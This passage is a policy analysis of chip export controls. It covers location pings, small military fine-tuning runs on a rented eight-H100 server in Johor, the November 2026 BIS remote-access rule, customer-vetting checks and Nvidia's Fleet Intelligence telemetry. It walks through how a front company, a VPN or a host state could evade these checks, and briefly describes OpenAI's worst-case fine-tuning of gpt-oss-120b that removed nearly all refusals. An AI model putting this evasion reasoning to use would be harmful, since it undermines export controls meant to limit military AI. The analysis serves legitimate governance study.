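The CAIS Action Fund argues that locating a chip to within 50 miles adds little to what chip operators already monitor. They track power consumption and temperature, and power patterns could reveal when a customer is training a model. The comparison is fair for a check that only pings the chip, but it is less reassuring to a customer whose provider has to install software that handles both location data and these power and temperature readings.

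A provider that wants to protect its customers' privacy therefore needs to know exactly what the software sends, who receives it and how long they keep it. An inspector needs the same details to work out what the data could reveal about workloads. Signed replies alone contain no data on the computation, but power or utilisation readings might at least show when the server was working hard.

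## Testing a small conversion run against the location record

At 40% utilisation, the rented eight-H100 server could perform about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP in a week. Many conversion runs need far less. A widely used rule estimates the computation from the size of the model and the amount of text:

*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to calculate the model's output, and about four more to calculate how to change the parameter. Going through the same text twice doubles the number of tokens processed.

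Suppose a developer fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, about as much text as 750 long books. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8, or 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. The server performs 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so the run takes about 3.6 hours. A site with 10,000 H100s performs about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day at the same utilisation. The run is 0.012% of that, or about ten seconds of the whole site's work.

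Adjusting all 70 billion parameters would normally take more memory than one such server has, so the developer would probably keep them fixed and train a much smaller set of added parameters. This also takes somewhat less computation.

### How far the estimate holds

The table varies the size of the model and the amount of text.

| Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Time on eight H100s | Share of a day's work at a 10,000-chip site |
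|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 100 million | 4.8 × 10^18 | 25 minutes | 0.0014% |
| 70 billion | 100 million | 4.2 × 10^19 | 3.6 hours | 0.012% |
| 70 billion | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 1.5 days | 0.12% |
| 400 billion | 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 9 days | 0.7% |
| 400 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.4 years | 69% |

A single server could finish any of the runs in the first four rows within about a week. The run in the last row would need about 350 chips to finish in 20 days. An inspector could therefore rule out a single server as the site of that run, but not a large data centre, which could finish it in a day.

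Some newer models take less computation to adapt than their size suggests because they use only some of their parameters for each token. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as having 116.8 billion total parameters but only 5.1 billion active per token. The rule uses the active number, so 100 million tokens would take about 16 minutes on the server instead of six hours. The whole model still has to fit in memory, and chips tend to run such models less efficiently.

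Other factors make a real project larger than the estimate. Developers rarely get the result they want on the first attempt, and ten attempts at the 3.6-hour run would take a day and a half. The rule also leaves out the work of preparing the text, and it fits reinforcement learning poorly because the model spends much of that training generating answers for a scoring program to judge.

### Documented adaptations

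One of the best-documented military adaptations comes from South Korea, and nothing suggests it was prohibited there. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project of two universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, adapted Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first training stage used about 107 million tokens of public US military and government documents, plus 10 million tokens of general text, and took about two hours on two Nvidia B200 chips. All the training stages together took about 166 chip-hours.

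The original model correctly answered 72% of multiple-choice questions on defence. The score rose to 79% after the first stage and 86% after the last. A Qwen model with almost four times as many parameters scored 78%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 92%. Park and colleagues wrote the test from the same kinds of documents, and it measures knowledge of doctrine and military news rather than skill at planning an operation. The results are still good evidence that a small amount of computation can considerably improve a general model's knowledge of a military subject.

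The project also provides a check on the rule, which gives about 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP for the first stage. That stage took two hours on two B200s, which could have performed nearly six times as much computation at full speed, so utilisation was about 17%. At that utilisation, the 70-billion-parameter run would take about 8.4 hours on the Johor server rather than 3.6. A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so all the project's training stages would have occupied the server for about two days. That excludes the computation other models used to write the training questions and answers.

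EdgeRunner AI, a US company, used a larger set of examples. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company adapted gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, using 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The paper compares the adapted model with GPT-5 on four military tests at three levels of reasoning effort. The adapted model did significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven showed no significant difference, but two of the tests had fewer than 200 questions, so this is only limited evidence that the models perform equally well.

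FitzGerald and colleagues give the number of records but not the hours of computation. If each record were about 175 tokens long, like the question-and-answer pairs in the Korean project, one pass through the data would take about half an hour on the Johor server. The researchers did more than 40 full training runs, most with a single pass. Forty such passes would take about 21 hours, so the experiments together probably took much more computation than any one run, but still a modest amount.

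The best-known Chinese case is an older one, ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. In November 2024, The Japan Times (2024) carried a Reuters report that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built it from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on standard measures of text quality. The claimed figure of roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance, which Cheung also mentions, is for Vicuna-13B, not ChatBIT.

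Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or computing power, according to Pakistan Today's version of its report. The researchers used only 100,000 military dialogue records. If each was 500 tokens long, which is a guess, one pass would take 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 20 minutes on the Johor server. Cheung puts the original model's training data at one trillion tokens. The rule gives 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP for training on that much data, about 20,000 times as much, and Meta had already done that training.

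More recent reports show continuing interest but contain little about computation. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry were probably prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence tasks and had very likely used both foreign and domestic models. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found widespread use of distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. In one case, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so it could run on drones.

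These cases make small military adaptations entirely plausible, but they are not evidence that anyone has rented a server in a permitted country to carry one out.

### A more expensive case

Some conversions may need far more than one server. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to test what an attacker could do with it. They had in mind a skilled attacker with a large budget, for example a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time.

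At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 400,000 H100-hours. Using them would take nearly six years on one eight-chip server, or about 17 days on 1,000 chips. The $1 million is a hypothetical attacker's budget, not a minimum cost, so a cheaper attempt might achieve much of the same effect.

The fine-tuned model refused almost no unsafe requests and improved on many biology tests, but overall it still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's own safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "High" capability level for either biological and chemical risk or cybersecurity. That conclusion applies to a model from August 2025, and a developer can now start from stronger open-weight models.

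The Korean project taught a model facts and terms from documents, while OpenAI's test tried to push a model to its limit on a difficult skill. The location record is more relevant to the second kind of project, which needs a site with enough chips. But a developer could rent 1,000 chips lawfully present in Malaysia, and they would pass the same location check as eight chips would.

### An afternoon on the Johor server

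Suppose the missile institute's front company rents the server in Muar from 13:00 to 18:00, and its engineers use it to adapt the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of military text. A landmark in Singapore pings the chips every hour, and the registry lists the Malaysian data-centre company as their owner. An inspector is in the building all day.

| Time | On the server | Landmark | Registry | Inspector |
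|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nothing is running | Valid replies in 2 ms | Malaysian owner, licensed address | Eight genuine chips, correct serial numbers |
| 13:00 | The rental begins and the engineers load the model and text | Valid replies in 2 ms | No change | The same eight chips |
| 14:00 to 17:00 | The chips train the model, from 13:30 until about 17:10 | Valid replies in 2 ms at each of four checks | No change | The same eight chips, with the fans running faster |
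| 18:00 | The engineers have copied the new weights and deleted their files | Valid replies in 2 ms | No change | The same eight chips |

The inspector has the best chance of noticing something, because a busy server is hotter and louder than an idle one. But most servers in a commercial data centre are busy, and the inspector is there to check the chips, not to open a customer's files. If the inspector verified each chip's identity cryptographically, all eight would pass.

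An inspector would also be unlikely to be on site during the run. If inspectors visited for one randomly chosen eight-hour day a year, the chance of overlapping with a given 3.6-hour run would be about 1 in 750.

By the evening, most of the evidence is no longer in the building, and the chips are ready for the next customer. At two bytes per parameter, the adapted model is a 140-gigabyte file, which takes about 20 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the engineers trained only a small set of added parameters, they could copy just those in much less time.

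The record could still help later, but only if investigators got a tip from another source. If a defector told them a month afterwards that the institute had used this server, the pings would confirm that the server was in southern Malaysia that afternoon, and investigators could use the registry to find out whose rental contracts to ask for.

### Why more frequent pings do not help

The hourly checks give four readings during the training. Pinging every minute would give about 220, and pinging every second would give about 13,000. All of these readings would place the chips in the same area.

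Frequent pings reduce the time available for moving a chip between checks. With one ping a day, someone could in theory fly the server to Shenzhen, run the job there and fly it back. Two four-hour flights and 3.6 hours of training would leave about 12 hours for packing, customs and installation, which is impractical for so little computation but might just be possible. Hourly pings would rule out the trip, so pinging every minute would add almost nothing. None of these schedules affects a developer who leaves the server where it is.

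If a landmark kept every raw reply time, those times might, at best, show whether a server was busy or idle. Even a reliable sign of fine-tuning would be weak evidence of a prohibited purpose, because so many people adapt models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Some are probably just compressed copies, but fine-tuning is clearly common.

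*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats verifying a chip's location and verifying its workload as separate problems, as Avellar and Grunewald do. Scher and Thiergart suggest using location to find the chips, then examining the sites, possibly excluding those with too few chips for a large training run. Excluding small sites saves effort when the concern is a very large model, but when the concern is a small conversion run, it could rule out the Johor server before anyone examines it.

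### How location checks could still constrain a small run

Location checks might make even a small conversion run harder. They can help keep chips out of a prohibited country, which leaves fewer for everyone there. They can also push a developer towards hardware in another country, where a different government can investigate, and discourage anyone from moving a server to avoid an investigation.

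Scarcity matters most to an institute that wants its own hardware. Eight restricted chips cost about $240,000 at the average price in C4ADS's records of Chinese purchases, and checks that caught more smugglers would probably raise that price. But renting eight H100s for five hours would cost about $100 at $2.50 per chip-hour, so an institute that can rent abroad has little reason to buy chips.

A chip shortage would also have to be extreme to prevent such a small job inside China. Epoch AI's estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, about a third of them smuggled. If perfect location checks had stopped all the smuggling, about 1.3 million would have remained. A military institute could probably get eight of them for an afternoon, or use chips outside US controls.

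Running the finished model also takes hardware, which could be a better argument for keeping chips out. An army that wanted thousands of soldiers to consult a large model at once would need many accelerators. Small models, however, can run on consumer hardware. FitzGerald and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b could produce 23 tokens per second on a MacBook Air laptop and 262 on a high-end gaming graphics card. A converted model of that size could be useful in a country with no data-centre chips.

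Foreign law is a more serious obstacle than scarcity for a developer who rents. A provider may keep contracts, payment records and login addresses long after the customer has deleted the files, and local police could seize those records. A developer using a server at home in a friendly jurisdiction would not face that risk. Location checks add to the risk by making it harder to bring the server home, but they don't identify which of the provider's many customers the police should investigate.

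The deterrent to moving hardware is generally the strongest of these effects, but it is the least relevant to a short run. Smugglers have to worry about every future check if they need a server for years. A developer who needs one only for an afternoon can use it without moving it.

### A resident firm

How much these obstacles hinder a developer depends on who the developer is. An engineering company in Johor that lawfully owns one server already has its chips in the right place and under local law, so location checks barely hinder an afternoon's run. If the company adapts a model for the missile institute, it can send the result abroad as a file without moving a chip.

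The company has a lot to lose if someone finds out. Malaysian authorities can reach its premises, staff and bank accounts, and US officials could stop it from buying more controlled chips. A registry would make the company easy to find. These risks could considerably deter an established business, but the deterrence comes from the law and the chance of discovery, and a series of correct location checks does not increase that chance.

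### A foreign renter

The missile institute has to find a provider abroad, set up or borrow a front company, and get past any checks the provider makes on customers. Those steps probably cost much more than the $100 of chip time. Location checks are responsible for some of that added cost if the institute would otherwise have used smuggled chips at home, but not if it could still have obtained a server there.

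The legal risk is greater for people in Malaysia than for the engineers, who are in another country. Malaysian police could question the provider and perhaps arrest a local director of the front company. Losing the front company might delay the institute's next rental, but the engineers already have the weights from the first one.

Secrecy may worry an institute more than the price of renting a server, because renting means putting its training data on someone else's machine. Chinese military researchers have shown some concern about this. According to AsiaOne, researchers at PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, judged outside models unsuitable for classified information in a paper. Yet they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that the final system could run inside military networks, under their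 own control.

Keeping accelerators out of a prohibited country could therefore force a project with classified data to choose between using scarce domestic chips and risking exposure of the data abroad. The choice is easier for a project that uses public material. Park and colleagues needed only open documents and news, and a foreign provider who read those files would learn little beyond the customer's interest in military affairs.

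### The host state

Location checks are least likely to expose a violation by the host state. If the government of a permitted country adapts a model for its own army, in breach of a licence condition against military use, it can use chips that are already where they should be. It doesn't need to move them, and the local police answer to it.

The government could disconnect the server during training to protect its data. With hourly checks, the landmark would miss about four replies, which a network fault could easily explain and which would probably not be enough to flag the chips. Longer isolation would be harder to account for, and the government would have to refuse access or invent a reason.

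China can also be a host state for some chips, because BIS has reviewed certain exports there case by case since January 2026. A server licensed for a civilian company in Shanghai would be in the right place even if the company let a military institute use it.

Chinese military buyers have shown interest in this kind of work. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes procurement notices that two US House committees examined. One, from October 2024, requested a Chinese company's GLM models for a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. Another, from January 2026, requested servers for a command system that would support development with Qwen and DeepSeek. A third, from May 2026, required four families of models to work on a military network without internet access. The notices do not show which chips the military obtained. A chip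 kept permanently offline on such a network could not answer pings, and its long failure to respond might attract attention, whereas an afternoon's use of a civilian server would not.

A host state mainly risks its future chip supply. A government planning a data centre with tens of thousands of US chips would not want to lose its licences over one small run. But that threat works only if US officials can find out what the server was used for.

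## Checking who uses a chip from another country

Remote access means using a chip over a network from somewhere else, usually by renting it from a cloud provider. The customer opens an account, chooses how many chips to rent and receives login details for a server. The customer's engineers can then run commands on the server from their own computers in any country.

Fine-tuning suits this arrangement because little data has to cross a border. For the 3.6-hour run on the Johor server, the engineers would upload about half a gigabyte of text, and the server could download the open-weight model directly from a public site. The chips exchange far more data during training, but only with one another inside the server. An engineer in Beijing, about 4,400 km away, would wait at least 44 ms for a response to each command. That delay hardly matters in a job that takes hours.

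Every location check passes because a landmark server times only the path between itself and the chip, which doesn't include the customer's connection. Inspections and return requests find nothing wrong either, since the chips never leave the building. The provider can see the internet address a customer logs in from, but a virtual private network can mask it (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). The provider could also time the customer's connection, as a landmark times a chip. But a slow connection would prove little, and a customer could get a fast one by working through a rented computer in Singapore.

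### Chinese companies and chips in Southeast Asia

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published Tan's article in May 2026, six months before BIS restricted this kind of rental. Its most specific case is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Tan cites, INF Tech remotely used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. It was training AI systems for finance and science, so the case shows that remote access works, but not that anyone has used it for weapons.

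Tan argues that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model. Tan's further claim that they are orders of magnitude too few to train a new one now looks too strong. If the chips are about as fast as B200s, they could perform roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. At that rate, they would take about a year and a half to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took to train.

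Larger companies have done the same. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities also sought access to restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, though they may not have obtained it.

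These are mostly large, long-term arrangements, and Tan says customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years. Journalists can learn about a contract of that size from company filings or people in the industry. A five-hour rental of one server would leave them much less to find, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence of how often such rentals happen.

### Which data centres the BIS rule covers

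For years, US export rules treated owning a chip and renting one differently. The law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. Guidance dated 31 May from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A supplier could therefore need a licence to sell a server to a Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary, but not to rent the subsidiary cloud access to an identical server in Malaysia.

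The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly closes this gap. A company now needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines those customers as entities with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Supplying the computing power indirectly, or to someone else on such an entity's behalf, also counts.

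The total therefore depends more on the customer's legal nationality than on where its engineers work. It would include a Chinese company's staff in Kuala Lumpur but not an American company's staff in Shanghai.

If a data centre starts supplying a significant volume to these customers, even long after its chips arrive, its owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence under the rule. Morrison Foerster says this applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale. A server maker also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made product.

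Data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future exports. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exemption for US-headquartered companies in Malaysia and the other four higher-risk countries depends on monthly reports.

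Most of this information concerns the customer's identity, but one exemption depends on the workload. The data-centre licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems run on the same kinds of chips as language models, so a provider relying on the exemption would have to check that the customer was training a recommender or rely on the customer's statement.

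BIS also intends to put pressure on host governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face measures including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. That gives Malaysia a reason to supervise its data centres, but its officials can't act on a rental they don't know about.

Chinese companies may still be able to rent from a data centre inside the United States. The new licence applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and Tan explains that it doesn't cover a sale to a company operating in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that had passed the House when Tan wrote, would cover both routes by treating remote access itself as an export. Tan thinks Chinese companies have probably preferred third countries anyway, because US authorities can collect intelligence more easily at home.

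### The threshold and the eight-chip rental

The rule counts computing power as significant when its aggregate "total processing performance", or TPP, is above 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary of a 2025 rule that BIS never enforced, provides a check on this figure. It equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip. At that rate, the threshold is about 760 H100s. The table compares the threshold with the rentals discussed so far, assuming a Blackwell chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100.

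| Rental | Approximate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | 126,000 | 1% |
| 94 such servers | 11.9 million | 99% |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 times |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 times |

The missile institute's rental is therefore about a hundredth of the size that would trigger the November rule. Even if the institute rented the server in its own name instead of through its front company, the rule would not require a licence, as long as the data centre had no other customers from the listed countries. Other restrictions might still apply, such as the older rule on US persons who knowingly support weapons work.

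The length of the rental doesn't affect this result, because TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A customer that ran 750 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation would stay below the threshold and perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for more than 200,000 runs the size of the one in Johor.

The eight chips could matter if they counted towards a larger total. Morrison Foerster say the threshold applies to what a data centre supplies to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests a combined total for all those customers. Wiley refer to computing power supplied to "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own limit. If the total is combined, a data centre that already rented 94 servers to Chinese companies would cross the threshold with one more, so the missile institute's five hours could make a licence necessary.

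That would happen only if the data centre knew who the front company was working for. Even then, the licence would apply to the data centre's total, not the institute's run. An operator could avoid the problem by turning away the last customer.

A provider that splits its chips between buildings may still exceed the threshold, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how to add up the sites. The consultation closes on 19 January 2027.

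BIS set the threshold with large models in mind. In the rule, it says it is concerned about computing power on a scale that can train or run advanced models, which could then help develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. Tan had similarly recommended that BIS examine licence applications only for clusters big enough to train frontier models. A much lower threshold would cover more conversion runs, but it would also subject thousands of small rentals to investigation. Tan warns that cloud providers would bear most of the cost of vetting customers, and that this cost might push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips.

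### Conditions in licences and sales contracts

BIS could control smaller rentals through the licences for individual shipments, by requiring that the owner never rent any of the chips to customers from arms-embargoed countries. Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS has this power, as does Tan, who adds that BIS had not historically used it to control remote access.

Under such a condition, renting the Johor server to the missile institute would be a violation from the first minute. The provider would no longer have to add up TPP, but it would still have to recognise that the front company was acting for the institute.

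A chip maker or distributor can also set conditions in its sales contracts without a government requirement. Nvidia did this when it required emerging cloud providers outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps show where their chips are. A seller worried about remote users would need different terms, such as a ban on renting to certain customers, a duty to identify every customer's owners or a right to audit rental records.

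A limit on the share of revenue a provider earns from Chinese companies would be a poor way to catch a small run. A provider with 1,000 H100s earns about $22 million a year if it rents them continuously at $2.50 per chip-hour. The institute's afternoon rental would cost $100, less than 0.001% of that. A revenue limit could stop a provider from building its business around Chinese customers. Only a complete ban would cover this rental, and the provider would still have to identify the customer.

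### What customer checks would find

Avellar and Grunewald describe four checks on users and uses. They designed most of the checks for companies that export chips. In July 2026, when cloud access was not directly regulated, they treated use of the checks by cloud providers mainly as a future possibility. The November rule makes customer checks an immediate concern for large providers.

The table shows the results of the four checks on the same 3.6-hour run for each of three customers. The first is the missile institute, renting from abroad in its own name, and the second is its front company. The third is a lawful resident customer, an engineering company in Johor with a real business and no restricted owners.

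| Check and rating | Foreign institute in its own name | Front company | Resident engineering company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership (medium) | Probably identifies it before the rental | Finds the institute only if the ownership trail leads there | Confirms a genuine business |
| Audit of those checks (medium) | Could reveal that the provider ignored a warning | Finds no fault if the provider searched properly | Finds no fault |
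| Declared use against line of business (low) | Raises an alarm if the declaration is honest | Passes with a suitable cover story | Passes if the declared work is plausible |
| Audit of capacity supplied (medium) | Eight chips for five hours | Eight chips for five hours | Eight chips for five hours |

The ratings cover violations of every size and are probably too generous for a single short rental.

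### Identity and ownership

Avellar and Grunewald describe an enhanced "know your customer" check in which the company collects the customer's legal name, registration number, address, parent companies, main shareholders and directors. The company also asks how the customer intends to use the chips and obtains a declaration that the use is not military. It then compares the names with several US government lists, including the Entity List of organisations subject to special licensing and the Military End-User List. Commercial software can search corporate records for less obvious connections.

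The missile institute would have difficulty passing in its own name, but the front company might pass easily, because a nominee can hold its shares and its directors may have no public link to the institute. Avellar and Grunewald identify incomplete or outdated data as the main weakness of the commercial software. The software would have few records to search for a company registered last month with one shareholder and no history.

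The resident company should pass, since nothing is wrong with its identity. If it runs the job for the missile institute and sends the weights abroad, an ownership check can't reveal this, because the institute is a client and doesn't own any part of the company.

Cost is another obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve the enhanced check for high-risk cases, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business. That makes sense for a shipment of servers worth millions of dollars, but a provider that earns $100 from a rental cannot spend a day investigating who owns the customer. It could instead check each customer once, when the account opens, and refuse short rentals to new companies with unclear owners, though some honest start-ups would lose access.

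The check also happens at one point in time. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as a pre-export screen that does not work for continuous monitoring. A customer that passes could change owners two months later, or lend its login to someone else the same day.

### Auditing the checks

An independent auditor can test whether a company investigated its customers or deliberately avoided finding out who they were. In the proposed system, the company would upload a standard report on each customer above a certain size. The report would cover the customer's owners, sites and intended use, as well as any warning signs and how the company resolved them. BIS software would compare the reports with licences and shipment records to find customers without a report. BIS officials would then review the high-risk cases.

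An audit would be most useful against a careless or complicit provider. If the Malaysian company's software had found a match for the missile institute and the company had rented to it anyway, the auditor might find the warning in the company's files. If the company had searched honestly and found only a trading firm, the audit would confirm that it had followed the procedure.

The proposal depends on a size threshold, which Avellar and Grunewald leave for BIS to choose. They acknowledge that a company might avoid scrutiny by not reporting that a customer had crossed the threshold. Comparing reports with shipments can expose this omission when the customer buys chips. Rentals produce no shipments, so an auditor of a cloud provider would also need its billing records.

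### Declared use and line of business

For this check, the customer declares its line of business, its intended workloads and where it will run them. An auditor compares the declaration with company registers, annual reports and other public documents. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biological research laboratory whose computing use is unusually high.

A conversion run might not look unusual. The front company could register as a mapping business and say that it is fine-tuning an image model on satellite photographs, which would be true but incomplete. The engineering company in Johor could say that its model reads technical manuals. Using eight chips for an afternoon would be normal for either stated purpose.

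Avellar and Grunewald rate the check low because an adversary with moderate resources can defeat it, and they expect it to fail against anyone who can set up or buy a suitable company. They suggest using it alongside other checks, or for customers in places with little risk of diversion. If investigators later found military data in the customer's possession, the customer's signed declaration could still help show that it had lied.

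### Auditing the capacity each customer received

In a compute provisioning audit, the cloud provider gathers logs of the chips it allocated to each customer, along with bills and any utilisation data. It calculates the FLOP for each job and checks the total against the chip-hours on the customer's bills. Avellar and Grunewald propose sending reports to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

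For the afternoon in Johor, the bill would show eight chips for five hours, or 40 chip-hours. If the provider had no utilisation data and assumed 40%, it would report about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP, somewhat more than the 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP the training took. The figure would be the same whether a hospital, a trading firm or a missile institute had rented the server.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting these audits to customers above some number of chip-hours per quarter, so the rental might not appear in a report. Any limit above 40 chip-hours would exclude a customer that rented the server only once.

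An audit for the November rule would have to measure how many chips the covered customers could use at the same time, because the rule's threshold concerns capacity. Total FLOP measures how much work a customer did over six months. The auditor should be able to get the number of chips from the allocation logs if the provider has correctly identified which customers are covered.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a customer could evade a limit by dividing its work among several providers. They propose that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. This could expose a group of front companies that together rented 1,000 chips from ten data centres, especially if they shared a director or a bank account. But the missile institute needs only one server, so it can rent from one provider and stay far below any likely limit.

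## Adding evidence of what a chip computes

A signed reply to a ping contains no data about a chip's work, but the software that sends the reply can also report such data, as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does. Nvidia says the software can read a GPU's condition but not change its settings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia therefore could not use the service to switch off a chip it found in China.

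The service was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025, but in November 2026 the company said it would require it at emerging cloud providers ("neoclouds") outside the United States. The Malaysian owner of the server in Johor could well be one of these providers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new compliance chief will answer to the chief executive and the board. Nvidia gave no start date, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026), so some providers may not have installed the software yet.

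### What Fleet Intelligence collects

A small program called an agent runs on each server and streams readings to Nvidia's cloud service, where the provider can view them on a dashboard. BIS would presumably have to ask Nvidia or the provider for the readings. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists every field. The table gives the main fields and their probable values for the afternoon when the missile institute's front company rented the Johor server and trained a model from 13:30 until about 17:10.

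| Kind of data | Examples | That afternoon in Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | GPU serial numbers, server name, time of last restart | The usual eight chips |
| Network address | Public and private internet addresses | The data centre's usual addresses |
| Effort | Power, energy, temperature, utilisation | High for about 3.6 hours |
| Type of work | Activity of the circuits that multiply matrices, memory in use | Heavy matrix arithmetic, memory nearly full |
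| Traffic | Bytes sent between chips, and between each chip and the rest of the server | Heavy traffic among the eight chips |

The list has no field for the model, the training data, the user or the user's purpose. It also has no field for an estimated location, which Nvidia may calculate on its own servers from signal delay. The dashboard does show "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, but NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says customers assign machines to these zones by hand, so a zone is only the provider's claim about where a machine is.

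The service keeps its data for 365 days by default. Investigators who got a tip a month after the rental could therefore still see from the power and utilisation graphs that somebody had used all eight chips heavily that afternoon.

Those readings are only as trustworthy as whoever controls the server, because the agent runs in the server's own operating system. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, so a provider can check what the agent sends. The service also checks each GPU's firmware cryptographically every day, but only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, so it would collect activity data from the H100s in Johor without that check.

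One software agent can supply both location evidence and a detailed record of activity. How much an inspector can learn about a workload depends partly on which data the agent's designers choose to collect.

### Busy, training or prohibited

An inspector might want to establish that the server in Johor was busy that afternoon, that it was training a model rather than answering queries, and that the training served a prohibited purpose. Power readings are enough to show that the server was busy. To identify training, the inspector needs a pattern that training produces and other work does not. Proving a prohibited purpose requires evidence about the data, the customer or the finished model.

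The table applies the main methods to the 3.6-hour run, assuming that each works as intended and nobody interferes with it.

| Method | Busy? | Training? | Prohibited purpose? | What the checker learns about lawful customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from the chips' own sensors | Yes | Probably | No | When and how hard they work |
| Current probe on each chip's power cable | Yes | Probably | No | The same, in finer detail |
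| Power meter for the whole site | No, the run is too small | No | No | Very little |
| Recording traffic in and out of the site | Perhaps | Perhaps | Only if someone reads the traffic | Potentially everything they send |
| Attested software | Not by itself | Shows which program was loaded | No | Which programs they use |
| Recomputing samples of the run | Yes | Yes | Only if someone judges the data | Some of their data and their model |

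### Recognising training from a chip's sensors

For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much computation as inference. Training also runs in repeated steps, which leave a pattern in the chip's power use and memory traffic.

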